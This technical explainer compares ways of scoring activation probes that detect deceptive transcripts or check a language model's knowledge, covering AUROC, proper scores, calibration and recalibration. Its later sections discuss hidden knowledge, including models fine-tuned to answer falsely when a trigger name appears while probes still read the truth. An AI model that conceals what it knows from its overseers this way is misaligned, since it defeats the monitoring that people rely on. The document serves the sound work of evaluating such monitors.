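Let π be the base rate. We set c to the probe's output on a randomly drawn transcript and average L(c) over many such draws.

1. The false-alarm part of L(c) is c(1 − π) × FPR(c), where FPR(c) is the false positive rate at threshold c.
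2. With a calibrated probe, a share c of the transcripts with output c are deceptive, so weighting each draw by c is the same as drawing only deceptive transcripts and multiplying by π. The false-alarm part therefore averages π(1 − π) times the mean of FPR(c) over the deceptive transcripts' outputs.
3. That mean is the chance that a random honest transcript scores higher than a random deceptive one, or 1 − AUROC.
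4. The miss part gives the same result, with weights of 1 − c and draws from the honest transcripts. Ties count fully in the false-alarm part and not at all in the miss part, so they count as half on average.

Adding the parts and rearranging gives

AUROC = 1 − (average of L(c)) / (2π(1 − π))

Probe C is calibrated on its test set, so it can serve as a check. Five per cent of its outputs are 0.2, where L is 0.008, and the rest are 0, where L is 0, so L averages 0.0004. Dividing this by 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 and subtracting the result from 1 gives 0.98, which is C's AUROC. For probe A, every draw gives c = 0.01, so L is always 0.0099 and the same calculation gives its AUROC of 0.5.

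This example also shows what Hand objected to. A's AUROC is based on its cost at c = 0.01, while C's is based on its costs at 0.2 and 0. How bad a miss is compared with a false alarm depends on the problem and shouldn't change with the probe. Hand likens comparing AUROCs to measuring one person in inches and another in centimetres, then deciding who is taller from the numbers alone.

Hand's alternative, the H measure, uses the same distribution of c for every classifier. It is the fraction by which a classifier reduces the average misclassification loss, compared with one that can't separate the classes at all. Ideally the researcher chooses the distribution. The original default was a hump centred on 0.5 that falls to zero at both ends, because Hand thought equal weights gave too much importance to extreme values of c.

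That default would suit few safety monitors, for which misses are usually much worse than false alarms. In *Notes on the H-measure of classifier performance*, Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2021) instead recommend a distribution that peaks at the base rate, because missing the rarer class is usually worse than missing the more common one. But with a base rate of 1%, the distribution peaks at c = 0.01 and has a mean of about 0.34, so most of the weight is still on users who are far less worried about misses than the reviewer is.

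Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, defend AUROC by dropping the assumption that users choose the best threshold. They consider that assumption too optimistic, partly because the best threshold on one dataset may not be the best on the next. They instead assume that, for every classifier, c is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and that the threshold is the score of a randomly chosen case, regardless of c. The expected loss then falls linearly as AUROC rises.

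Hand and Anagnostopoulos accept the mathematics but find the behaviour it describes unrealistic. Someone screening for a disease that affects one person in two million wouldn't consider flagging 90% of the population, yet choosing the threshold at random would make that as likely as flagging any other share. Someone monitoring for rare deception wouldn't consider flagging such a large share either, which is one reason to report the detection rate at fixed false-alarm rates.

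Neither side disputes that AUROC measures how well scores separate two classes. Hand's critique therefore applies to using AUROC to choose between alarms, not to the claim that deception can be read from the activations. Even for that choice, AUROC can be reasonable if a fixed budget limits the number of flags. Flores and colleagues show that when exactly K cases can be flagged, the total loss is a constant minus the number of true positives, so only the ranking matters. A team that can read 50 transcripts would catch all 10 deceptive ones with either B or C, but an average of 0.5 with A. If K is known, the number caught in the top K is the more direct measure. Flores and colleagues recommend AUROC when K varies.

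### Costs that nobody has

Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017) make a similar complaint about the Brier score in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*. They imagine a group of cancer patients, 20% of whom have disease that has spread to the lymph nodes. Removing the nodes does fairly little harm, while leaving diseased ones in leads to a recurrence. One test detects 95% of the affected patients but also flags 50% of the unaffected ones. The other detects only 50% of the affected patients but flags just 5% of the unaffected ones. Doctors would prefer the first test because it misses fewer affected patients, but its Brier score is 0.41 and the second test's is 0.14, where lower is better. If calibrated probabilities replace the yes-or-no results, the scores are closer, at 0.139 and 0.117, but the second test still scores better.

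This result follows from the cost model. With yes-or-no outputs, the sensitive test does better when c is below 0.2 and the specific test does better when c is above it. The Brier score gives 80% of its weight to values of c above 0.2. As Flores and colleagues put it, the score averages over cost ratios that no clinician would consider plausible. Assel and colleagues object to using the Brier score to decide whether a test should go into practice. They do not reject it as an overall measure of predictions, and they have used it themselves in the early stages of building models.

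They recommend net benefit instead:

net benefit = (true positives as a share of all cases) − (false positives as a share of all cases) × c/(1 − c)

At a threshold of 5%, a miss is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. The sensitive test then has a net benefit of 0.169 and the specific one 0.098. Treating everyone has a net benefit of 0.158, so it too is better than using the specific test. For the reviewer with c = 0.01, net benefit is 0.0096 for probes B and C and 0 for A, so using A is no better than reading nothing.

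Plotting net benefit against the threshold gives a decision curve. It contains the same information as a Murphy diagram, because net benefit equals the base rate minus L(c)/(1 − c), so the two measures rank probes identically at any single threshold. The F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of positives found, can favor the wrong test when one kind of error is much worse than the other. *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently* (Assel and Vickers, 2025) gives a cancer detection example in which F1 was highest for a more specific test, although missing a cancer was far worse than an unnecessary biopsy.

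Net benefit at one threshold requires the user to know c fairly precisely. Users often know only a range from a to b, and Flores and colleagues adapt the Brier score to average L(c) over that range. They replace every output below a with a and every output above b with b, and compute the Brier score. They then subtract the Brier score of the true labels treated in the same way, and divide the difference by 2(b − a).

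For a reviewer who is sure only that c is between 0.005 and 0.05, the average loss per 1,000 transcripts is 9.4 with A and 1.1 with either B or C. The bounded score is proper but not strictly proper, because it treats all outputs above b the same, and likewise all outputs below a. B's 0.9 and C's 0.2 are both above 0.05, so the difference between them doesn't matter to this reviewer.

In the lymph node example, Flores and colleagues limited c to between 5% and 20%, and the sensitive test scored better, at 0.12 against 0.18 (both figures are twice the average cost). Their results for prediction models in the same table are less convincing, because a model that underestimates risk scores slightly better than its well-calibrated counterpart. That shouldn't happen with a proper score and a million simulated patients.

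They also applied the method to real data on breast cancer risk, where guidelines recommend a preventive drug at thresholds between 1.66% and 3%. One model, trained with a 2% threshold in mind, had a Brier score of 0.0415, much worse than the other three models' 0.0263. But within the recommended range, its score was about 18% better than that of the other three.

A bounded score depends on the range, and a developer who chose the range after seeing the results could probably find one that favoured the preferred probe. Publishing the whole Murphy diagram reduces this risk, because readers can apply their own costs. In *Weighted Brier Score*, Zhu, Zheng and Chan (2024) propose a smooth, asymmetric weighting of c instead of sharp limits. Flores and colleagues reply that clinicians can't easily say how spread out such a distribution should be. For monitors, the base rate may be as uncertain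 as the costs. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) accounts for an uncertain base rate by fixing c and averaging over possible base rates.

Developers can also use such weights when they fit a probe. Buja and colleagues suggest concentrating the weight near the threshold that matters. They expect this to help most with linear models, which often can't match the true probabilities everywhere. Most safety probes are linear, so they are good candidates for this approach.

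### What researchers report

Flores and colleagues surveyed 2,610 papers from the 2024 ICML (machine learning), FAccT (fairness and accountability) and CHIL (health) conferences. They used the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku to identify papers with binary classifiers and list the measures each paper reported.

| Measure | ICML | FAccT | CHIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 55.8% | 61.3% | 33.6% |
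| AUROC | under 25% | under 25% | 78.8% |

Fewer than 15% of the papers reported a proper score such as log loss or the Brier score, and at ICML fewer than 5% did. A second model broadly confirmed the counts, and the researchers checked a few papers by hand. The survey covers classifiers in general, so it doesn't show how often papers on safety probes use each measure.

Flores and colleagues conclude that common scoring practice doesn't fit how classifiers are usually used, because most support separate decisions with uncertain costs, for which they recommend proper scores. The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than the evidence for the counts, because it depends on how the second model classified the decisions in each paper. The researchers left those classifications out of their summary because the task required more complex reasoning.

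## How is calibration separated from discrimination?

Probes B and C sort the 1,000 transcripts into the same two groups, but B's Brier score is 0.0325 and C's is 0.0080. *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (Murphy, 1973) splits the Brier score into three parts that show where such a difference comes from. They measure how hard the test set is, how far the outputs are from the observed frequencies, and how well the groups separate deceptive transcripts from honest ones.

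### Murphy's decomposition

Put all transcripts with the same output into one group. Suppose a probe outputs f for a group in which a share o of the transcripts is deceptive. The group's average Brier score is

o(1 − f)² + (1 − o)f² = (f − o)² + o(1 − o)

This is the same algebra as in the proof that the Brier score is strictly proper, with the observed frequency o in place of the true probability. The squared gap (f − o)² is the group's miscalibration, which would be zero if the probe had output o instead of f. The remainder, o(1 − o), is small when nearly all or nearly none of the group is deceptive.

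Now average over the groups, weighting each by its size. The average of o is the base rate π, so the average of o(1 − o) equals π(1 − π) minus the average of (o − π)². This gives

Brier score = π(1 − π) + average of (f − o)² − average of (o − π)²

or uncertainty plus miscalibration minus resolution. Uncertainty is the score from always stating the base rate. Resolution is high when the groups' frequencies are far from the base rate. Weather forecasters call the miscalibration term "reliability", although a higher value is worse.

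| Probe | Uncertainty | Miscalibration | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0099 | 0 | 0 | 0.0099 |
| B | 0.0099 | 0.0245 | 0.0019 | 0.0325 |
| C | 0.0099 | 0 | 0.0019 | 0.0080 |

B outputs 0.9 for a group of 50 transcripts in which the frequency is 0.2. That group contributes 0.05 × 0.7² = 0.0245 to miscalibration, and the other 950 transcripts contribute almost nothing. B's resolution is 0.05 × 0.19² + 0.95 × 0.01² = 0.0019. C has the same groups and therefore the same resolution, so B and C differ only in calibration. A puts every transcript in one group and outputs the base rate, so its miscalibration and resolution are both zero.

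Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* reaches the same result by subtracting scores. The method replaces every output with its group's observed frequency, then computes a recalibrated score. Miscalibration is the original score minus the recalibrated score. Resolution is the score from always predicting the base rate minus the recalibrated score. The same subtraction works for log loss, where B's score splits into 0.056 + 0.069 − 0.031 = 0.094 nats. Bröcker's *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) showed that every proper score has such a decomposition.

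The scoring rule still affects how large the resolution looks. B and C remove 19% of the uncertainty under the Brier score but 55% under log loss, which gives much more credit for lowering the chance of deception in 950 transcripts from 1% to zero.

Siegert also points out that the base rate is often a poor reference. One example used a score for numerical forecasts, measured in degrees, to evaluate forecasts of European summer temperatures. The resolution fell from 0.079 to 0.043 degrees when the reference changed from the long-run distribution to a forecast based on the previous year. Similarly, a researcher who wants to know what a probe adds to reading the text could use a text classifier as the reference.

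Resolution and AUROC both describe discrimination, but resolution also depends on the share of transcripts that are deceptive. If half were deceptive and B separated the classes equally well, its resolution would rise from 0.0019 to about 0.23, while its AUROC would stay at 0.98. Unlike AUROC, resolution doesn't depend on which group of transcripts gets the higher score, so swapping B's two outputs would leave its resolution unchanged but lower its AUROC to 0.02.

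### Reliability diagrams and ECE

A reliability diagram plots the observed frequency against the stated probability. If a probe is perfectly calibrated, all its points lie on the diagonal. A probe overstates the probability at points below the diagonal and understates it at points above. B's diagram has one point close to the origin and another far below the diagonal, at a stated probability of 0.9 and an observed frequency of 0.2. Murphy's miscalibration term is the average squared vertical distance from the diagonal, and ECE is the average absolute vertical distance, both weighted by the number of cases at each point.

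Probes rarely give two transcripts the same output, so researchers usually group outputs into bins, often ten of equal width, and compare each bin's average output with its share of positive cases.

The number of bins can change the result a lot. In a 2020 paper also called *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan plotted 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 bins and got three very different diagrams.

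Equal-width bins work especially badly for rare properties, because nearly all outputs can fall into the lowest bin. Suppose 10 of 1,000 transcripts are deceptive. A probe outputs 0.02 for 500 honest transcripts and 0 for the other 500, which include all 10 deceptive ones. The average output and the observed frequency in the lowest bin are both 0.01, so the ECE is 0. Yet the probe gives the higher output to the group with no deceptive transcripts, and its AUROC is 0.25. Grouping by exact output would give an ECE of 0.02, twice the base rate.

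Small test sets inflate ECE because chance produces gaps between predicted and observed frequencies, and ECE averages the absolute values of these gaps, so they can't cancel out. If a perfectly calibrated probe's outputs are spread evenly over ten bins, its ECE will average about 0.03 with 1,000 independent test cases and about 0.10 with 100. An ECE of 0.05 could therefore indicate real miscalibration on the larger test set but be lower than a perfectly calibrated probe would average on the smaller one.

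### Letting the data choose the bins

The 2020 paper proposes a method called CORP that replaces hand-picked bins with isotonic regression, which fits the best curve that never falls as the output rises. The usual algorithm sorts the cases by output and starts with each case in its own group. When a group has a higher frequency of positives than the next group up, the algorithm merges the two, and it repeats this until the frequencies never decrease. For example, if six cases have the labels 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 in order of output, the third and fourth merge and the fitted probabilities are 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. The final groups act as the bins, so nobody has to choose their number or boundaries.

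CORP also gives an exact decomposition for any proper score, using the fitted probabilities as the recalibrated forecast. With ordinary bins, the terms of Murphy's decomposition generally don't add up to the Brier score, because they are computed from bin averages instead of the actual outputs.

Among the Niamey forecasts, the European weather centre's 52-member ensemble is a real counterpart to probe B. Its Brier score was 0.266, worse than the 0.244 from always stating the base rate. Its discrimination was 0.044, compared with 0.032 and 0.030 for two competitors with better Brier scores, but its miscalibration of 0.066 more than cancelled out that advantage. A purely statistical forecast was best overall, with a Brier score of 0.206, discrimination of 0.056 and miscalibration of 0.017.

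Recalibrating the ensemble would lower its score to 0.200 on these 86 days, but probably not on the next 86. Bröcker warns in *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* that a decomposition computed from a sample overstates how much recalibration could improve the score. The fitted frequencies partly follow noise in the sample, which makes both miscalibration and resolution look larger than they are. CORP diagrams can include bands that show how far a calibrated forecast's curve would stray from the diagonal by chance. The bands assume independent cases, so they would be too narrow for a test set with many similar transcripts from one task.

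### Turning scores into probabilities

A researcher has to convert a difference-of-means probe's scores into probabilities before the probe can receive a Brier score. Platt scaling does this with the logistic curve

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(as + b))

where s is the probe's score. The researcher chooses a and b to minimise log loss on labelled cases that played no part in fitting the probe. With a = 0.02 and b = 1, for example, a score of −240 becomes 0.02 and a score of 3 becomes 0.74. The arbitrary scale of the direction no longer matters, because doubling every score would simply halve a.

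Isotonic regression can also recalibrate scores, without assuming a particular curve. It needs more data than Platt scaling, which estimates only two numbers. With few cases, it can assign probabilities of exactly 0 or 1 to the lowest and highest scores, as in the six-case example. A single new case that contradicts one of those probabilities would then make the log loss infinite.

Platt scaling preserves the order of the scores when a is positive, so AUROC doesn't change. When a is negative, the order reverses and AUROC becomes one minus its old value. Isotonic regression never reverses the order of two cases, but it can create ties. In the six-case example, AUROC rises from 0.89 to 0.94 because a wrongly ordered pair becomes a tie. On the data used for fitting, AUROC can only rise or stay the same, but on new data the ties can also lower it.

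Neither method can add information. In notes on forecast verification, Zhu and Ebert write that statistical correction can in principle always fix reliability but can't improve resolution. In *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026) prove this for every proper score. A probe may lose information when it reduces thousands of activations to one score, so low resolution doesn't prove that the activations lack the information.

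Any baseline should get the same treatment as the probe. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) asked Qwen3-8B whether it could answer questions from SimpleQA, a hard set of factual questions, and used its probability of replying "Yes" as its confidence. The paper compared this confidence with the share of 100 sampled answers that were correct. The mean squared error was 0.601, worse than the 0.311 expected from random numbers, while a linear probe's error was 0.031.

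Isotonic regression on training questions reduced the error of the "Yes" probability to 0.028, slightly below the probe's. Replacing every "Yes" probability with one low number might have achieved much of this improvement, so it doesn't prove that the probabilities were informative. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the probe's error was still lower than the baseline's after the baseline's recalibration, at 0.047 against 0.074.

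### How well calibrated are probes in practice?

A probe can be well calibrated on data similar to its training data. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) studied language models that judge which of two answers is better. For each judge, they fitted a linear probe to the residual stream at the last token to predict whether the verdict was correct. They trained the probe with the Brier score on 4,000 examples, half with objectively correct answers and half with human preferences, and clipped its outputs to between 0 and 1. The test cases came from the same datasets.

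They compared the probes with the judge's stated confidence and two methods that sample ten verdicts. Self-consistency uses the share of samples that support a response, and majority voting uses the share that support the most common verdict. These were the ECEs across six judges on questions with objectively correct answers:

| Method | Lowest ECE | Highest ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.018 | 0.075 |
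| Stated confidence | 0.074 | 0.213 |
| Self-consistency | 0.130 | 0.260 |
| Majority voting | 0.109 | 0.261 |

On questions with objectively correct answers, the probe had the lowest ECE for all six judges. On human preferences, it was best for four, while majority voting was slightly better for the two Qwen judges but used about ten times as much computation. The comparison favours the probes somewhat because they learned from labelled verdicts and the baselines did not. Radharapu and colleagues also used the Kuiper statistic, giving more weight to confident outputs. This statistic needs no bins. It is the range of the running total of outcome minus output, with cases sorted by output. The probes again did best on the questions with objectively correct answers.

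The choice of training score also mattered. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge, the ECE on questions with objectively correct answers was 0.037 after training with the Brier score and 0.150 after training with log loss. Both scores are strictly proper, so propriety can't explain the gap. The limits of a linear probe, the training settings or the clipping are more likely causes. For another judge, GPT-OSS 20B, log loss did slightly better on the same questions.

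On JudgeBench, a benchmark outside the training data, the Llama judge's probe was better calibrated than the judge's stated confidence. Its ECE was 0.077, compared with 0.145 for stated confidence, which means its probabilities were closer on average to the observed accuracy. Both discriminated weakly, with an AUROC of 0.58, so the probe was no better at telling correct verdicts from wrong ones.

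Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, found the same separation in models that predict world events. They used probes to predict whether the model's answer would turn out to be correct, and compared each probe with the model's stated confidence. They ran a similar test on competition mathematics, using probes trained on a different set of problems. In that test, they compared the probes with the best method that did not use a probe, chosen separately for AUROC and ECE.

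| Model and task | Probe AUROC | Other AUROC | Probe ECE | Other ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B, forecasts | 0.756 | 0.758 | 0.044 | 0.093 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, forecasts | 0.768 | 0.669 | 0.054 | 0.287 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, forecasts | 0.783 | 0.691 | 0.102 | 0.255 |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 0.894 | 0.752 | 0.083 | 0.270 |
| Qwen3-8B with confidence training, mathematics | 0.929 | 0.865 | 0.143 | 0.125 |

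For Eternis-Forecaster, the probe's only advantage over the model's stated confidence was calibration. The model was right 70% of the time when its stated confidence was 0.93, and 44% of the time when it was 0.75. The probe's probabilities stayed close to the observed frequencies throughout.

The test set had 302 questions with ten answers each. A perfectly calibrated probe with evenly spread outputs would have an ECE of about 0.02 by chance alone if all 3,020 answers were independent, and nearly 0.06 if the ten answers to each question were always right or wrong together. The tested probe's ECE of 0.044 may therefore include little real miscalibration. However, the researchers picked this probe from a grid of several hundred that they had scored on the same answers, which probably makes its results look slightly better than they should.

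Both GLM models appear to gain in ranking as well as calibration, but their written reasoning sometimes already contained a draft answer or a probability. Without those cases, GLM-4.5-Air's probe still had an AUROC advantage of 0.110 (95% confidence interval 0.069 to 0.149). GLM-4.7-Flash's advantage was 0.055, with an interval that includes zero (−0.006 to 0.111), so only its calibration gain is clear.

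The last row of the table, for a version of Qwen3-8B trained to improve its stated confidence, shows the opposite pattern. The probe ranked the model's answers better than any alternative, but the model's stated confidence had a lower ECE than the probe after isotonic regression. Sarfati and colleagues did not recalibrate the probe, so the comparison doesn't show that the activations are a worse source of probabilities.

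*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) describes probes that detect conversations in which a model's output could have serious consequences. The researchers trained the probes on Llama-3.3-70B's activations from synthetic conversations, then tested them on six quite different datasets labelled by GPT-4o. The calibration curves were mostly above the diagonal, so the probes generally underestimated how often GPT-4o labelled a conversation high-stakes.

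The probes were especially poorly calibrated on two datasets. One had only 86 test cases, so small bins probably explain much of the problem. The other contained statements about mental health. The probes also ranked these cases poorly, and the researchers suspect that the probes had not learned what high stakes meant in that context. Most of the baseline language-model classifiers were poorly calibrated too.

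This affected how McKenzie and colleagues chose which cases to pass to a more expensive classifier. They wanted to pass on the most uncertain cases, which for a calibrated probe would be those with outputs near 0.5. Instead they chose the cases closest to the probe's median output, which requires only a ranking. Their test sets also had equal numbers of high-stakes and low-stakes cases. In ordinary traffic, where high-stakes conversations are presumably less common, the same outputs could overstate the risk.

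### What calibration adds to a claim about a model

A miscalibrated probe can still read real information from the activations, as B does. Sarfati and colleagues found that probes using attention to combine tokens were persistently overconfident, while another probe design had similar discrimination and much better calibration on the same model. Calibration therefore depends largely on the probe and the data used to fit it, so a high ECE is no reason to reject a claim that a property can be read from the activations.

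An alarm doesn't need calibrated outputs. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado show that if a conversion never reverses the order of the scores, any threshold on the converted outputs flags the same cases as some threshold on the original scores. A team with enough labelled data can therefore set a threshold directly on the original scores. Calibrated outputs are more convenient when the relative harm of false alarms and misses changes, because the team can calculate the new threshold from that alone.

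A claim about a model's degree of belief needs calibrated probe output. Suppose a probe outputs 0.9 for a statement, and a researcher concludes that the model considers the statement 90% likely to be true. If the probe is uncalibrated, the 0.9 means only that the probe ranks this statement above those with lower outputs.

The researcher also has to calibrate the probe against the right target. When Eternis-Forecaster stated 0.93 and was right 70% of the time, a probe trained on correctness should have output about 0.7. That output would match the model's accuracy, but it could be far from the model's own confidence. To support a claim about that confidence, the researcher would have to compare the probe's outputs with a separate measure of confidence, such as how often the model gives the same answer when asked repeatedly.

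## Does a model know more than it says?

To claim that a model has information its answers don't reflect, a researcher must show that a probe scores higher than the answers do. The comparison is fair only if both scores measure the same thing, but researchers often report AUROC for the probe and accuracy for the answers. A probe AUROC of 0.96 beside an answer accuracy of 0.50 suggests that the model has a great deal of information that doesn't show in its answers. In a 2026 experiment with almost exactly these results, the researchers closed most of the gap by moving a single threshold.

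### Probes and direct questions in 2023

*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of finding out what two early language models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, treat as true. Querying gives the model a question and measures the probability it assigns to an answer. A linear probe uses the model's activations to classify the answer as correct or incorrect. The test data came from BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about short passages), SciQ (science exam questions) and CREAK (true and false claims about well-known people and things).

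On held-out questions, the probes were more accurate than the queries and were well calibrated on all three datasets. The queries were reasonably well calibrated on SciQ but poorly calibrated on the other two.

Liu and colleagues tested whether the models' outputs contradicted their internal representations, since the probes' greater accuracy alone doesn't show this. For each question, they classed the probe's answer and the query's answer as confidently right, confidently wrong or uncertain. If a model often represented the truth internally but output something false, there should be many questions on which the probe was confidently right and the query confidently wrong. Such questions were common only on CREAK. On the other datasets, the probes' advantage came largely from better calibration on questions where the queries gave uncertain answers.

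The probes had also learned from many labelled examples, while the queried models had not been fine-tuned. To measure the effect of this difference, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct question-and-answer pairs and queried it again. The probe on the original model was still 1.7% more accurate than the fine-tuned model's answers on BoolQ, but those answers were 6.9% more accurate than the probe on SciQ and 4.0% more accurate on CREAK. Some of the apparent hidden knowledge may therefore have come from training the probes on the task.

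### A model that always answers YES

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, measured how much of such a gap requires access to activations. They gave 1,200 logic problems to Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters. Each problem listed some premises and asked whether a conclusion followed from them, YES or NO. The problems came from 30 proof structures, each written out for 20 topics. Half the conclusions were valid, and each of the others differed from a valid one by a single change in meaning, usually an added or removed negation.

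The model answered YES all 1,200 times, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. It also answered YES to 503 further false conclusions generated by fixed rules. But a logistic regression probe on the activations had an AUROC of 0.964 (95% confidence interval 0.950 to 0.976). The researchers tested the probe on each of the 30 proof structures after training it on the other 29, so it couldn't succeed by memorising structures.

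The model's own output already contained much of this information. Before choosing a token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a logit, a number that is higher for more probable tokens. The logit margin m is the logit of YES minus the logit of NO. If the model has to choose between these two words, the logistic regression formula converts m into the probability of YES, so the model answers YES whenever m is above 0. Computing m requires the model's output probabilities, but no probe, training or activations.

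The margin had an AUROC of 0.887, so valid conclusions usually got higher margins than false ones. However, every margin was above the model's threshold of 0, so this ranking never affected an answer. The threshold was far too low, with the average margin 4.6 standard deviations above it.

Villuri and colleagues then fitted a new threshold, again using 29 structures and testing on the remaining one. The threshold was about 2.93, so an answer counts as YES only if the model gives YES at least 19 times the probability of NO. This raised accuracy from 50% to 81.0%. The correction is Platt scaling with only the offset b fitted. Fitting the slope as well did no better.

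Two other methods had almost the same effect. Using the median margin as the threshold also gave 81.0% accuracy, without any labelled examples. Adding four worked examples to the prompt gave 81.4%, and the average margin moved from 4.64 standard deviations above the threshold to 0.01. The margin's AUROC on these trials barely changed, from 0.880 to 0.893, so the examples seem to have helped mainly by shifting the threshold. Letting the model reason at length before answering raised accuracy to 90.2%, more than any threshold on the original margins achieved.

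The median works as a threshold here because half the conclusions are valid. If only 1% were false, it would still reject half of all conclusions. The best threshold also depends on the prompt. Across 90 combinations of model, wording, answer words and option order, accuracy fell as the average margin moved away from 0 (rank correlation −0.93). A threshold fitted to one wording was only 63% to 75% accurate on wordings whose average margin differed by two standard deviations.

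Before it was trained on human preferences, Qwen3-0.6B already answered YES almost every time, with an average margin 2.6 standard deviations above 0. Its tendency to agree with whatever it was shown therefore probably did not come from that training.

### Why AUROC and accuracy don't compare

A probe whose outputs were all above one half would also have 50% accuracy on these trials, however well it ranked them. Probes avoid this because fitting them includes choosing an offset from labelled examples. The model's answers get no such adjustment, so fitting a threshold for the margin removes an advantage the probe already had.

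A fair comparison has to use the margin, which scores each answer on a continuous scale, as the probe does. Computing an AUROC from the YES and NO answers themselves isn't enough. With only two possible scores, AUROC is (TPR + 1 − FPR) / 2, which equals accuracy on a balanced test set, so a model that always answers YES would still score 0.5.

Villuri and colleagues repeated the test on larger Qwen3 models:

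| Measure | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of free answers | 0.500 | 0.932 | 0.848 |
| Accuracy when forced to choose YES or NO | 0.500 | 0.923 | 0.943 |
| Accuracy of the margin with a fitted threshold | 0.810 | 0.927 | 0.942 |
| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

For the 0.6B model, the probe's AUROC exceeds the accuracy of the answers by 0.464, but exceeds their AUROC by only 0.076. Comparing accuracies gives a similar result. The probe's accuracy is 0.898, which exceeds that of the answers by 0.398 before the threshold correction and by 0.088 after it.

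The gap in AUROC between probe and margin is similar for the two models, at 0.008 for the 8B model and 0.010 for the 4B model. Mixing the two scores by subtracting free-answer accuracy from probe AUROC gives gaps of 0.141 and 0.057, which would also suggest that the 8B model hides more. The 8B model's accuracy was lower mainly because 113 of its 1,200 answers contained neither YES nor NO. It got 93.7% of the others right.

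### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

When a model's answers are no better than chance, Villuri and colleagues use the probe and the margin together to distinguish three explanations:

| Case | AUROC of the margin | AUROC of the probe | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | High | High | A new threshold |
| Concealed | Near 0.5 | High | Access to the activations |
| Absent | Low | Low | Neither of these |

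The problem with Qwen3-0.6B's logic answers was mostly miscalibration. Only the concealed case fits the usual idea of hidden knowledge, in which the activations distinguish true from false but the output probabilities don't.

Some results don't fit this scheme. When the researchers replaced YES and NO with arbitrary letters, the 4B model's margin had an AUROC of 0.03 for one order of the options, meaning that it ranked nearly every false conclusion above nearly every valid one. No threshold can fix this, but reversing the ranking would give an AUROC of 0.97. The output still separated valid conclusions from false ones, but the model had matched them to the wrong letters.

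A low probe score is also weak evidence that a truth is absent, because another probe might find it. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) concludes that a truth probe can fail even when the truth is still linearly recoverable. This can happen if the model follows its instructions in every example used to fit the probe, because the probe then can't learn to distinguish the true answer from the answer the instructions call for.

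Some false conclusions in the logic problems were implausible whatever the premises, so a probe could detect them even if the model had not followed the argument. With the premises removed from the input, a probe still had an AUROC of 0.817. Removing the premises mattered much more for false conclusions that swapped the roles of the people or things in a valid conclusion. For these, the AUROC fell from 0.915 to 0.592.

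Villuri and colleagues therefore built a maze task that rules out this shortcut. The prompt describes an ant's moves on a grid and proposes a final position. Every false position is the true endpoint of another path of the same length, so the position alone doesn't indicate whether it is correct, and a probe given only the position had an AUROC of 0.500. Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time.

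| Length of path | AUROC of the margin | AUROC of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 6 moves | 0.538 | 0.581 |
| 2 to 3 moves | 0.587 | 0.704 |

On the longer paths, neither the probe nor the margin detected much sign of the answer, which suggests the model hadn't computed it. This result makes the high scores on the logic problems more credible, because the same method doesn't detect a verdict in every task.

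The shorter paths are better evidence of concealment than the logic problems. On the shorter paths, the margin was only 0.087 above chance and the probe was 0.204 above it, so the output contained less than half of the probe's advantage, compared with 83% on the logic problems. The result that Villuri and colleagues emphasise, that the activations add little to the output, therefore depends on the task.

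A small gap also remained in the larger models. The 4B model's gap was 0.010, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.001 to 0.019, and the interval for the 8B model only just excludes zero. The 4B model answered 82 logic problems incorrectly, and the probe was right on 52 of these (63.4%). Since the probe's overall accuracy was 95.0%, it must have been wrong on about 30 problems that the model got right. The probe corrected more errors than it introduced, but it didn't simply add to the model's correct answers.

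Researchers can also create concealment on purpose. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Their best probe recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those in its training data. A model can therefore keep a version of the truth that a probe can read while giving wrong answers, at least when it has been fine-tuned to give them. The experiment doesn't measure how often ordinary training has the same result.

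### Facts that a model fails to produce

The strongest evidence for hidden knowledge in ordinary models comes from factual questions. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) avoids mixing scores by defining knowledge as a ranking. For each question, it pairs every correct answer with every incorrect one. K is the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. K resembles AUROC, but it compares only answers to the same question and gives no credit for ties.

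The researchers used about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question from Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and had another language model label them. If the dataset's correct answer hadn't come up, they added it. They then computed K with a linear probe and with three scores based on the model's output:

- the probability of generating the answer
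- the same probability, adjusted for length
- P(True), the probability that the model calls the answer correct when asked

The probe had a higher K than any of these for every model and question type. Its average advantage over the best of them was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

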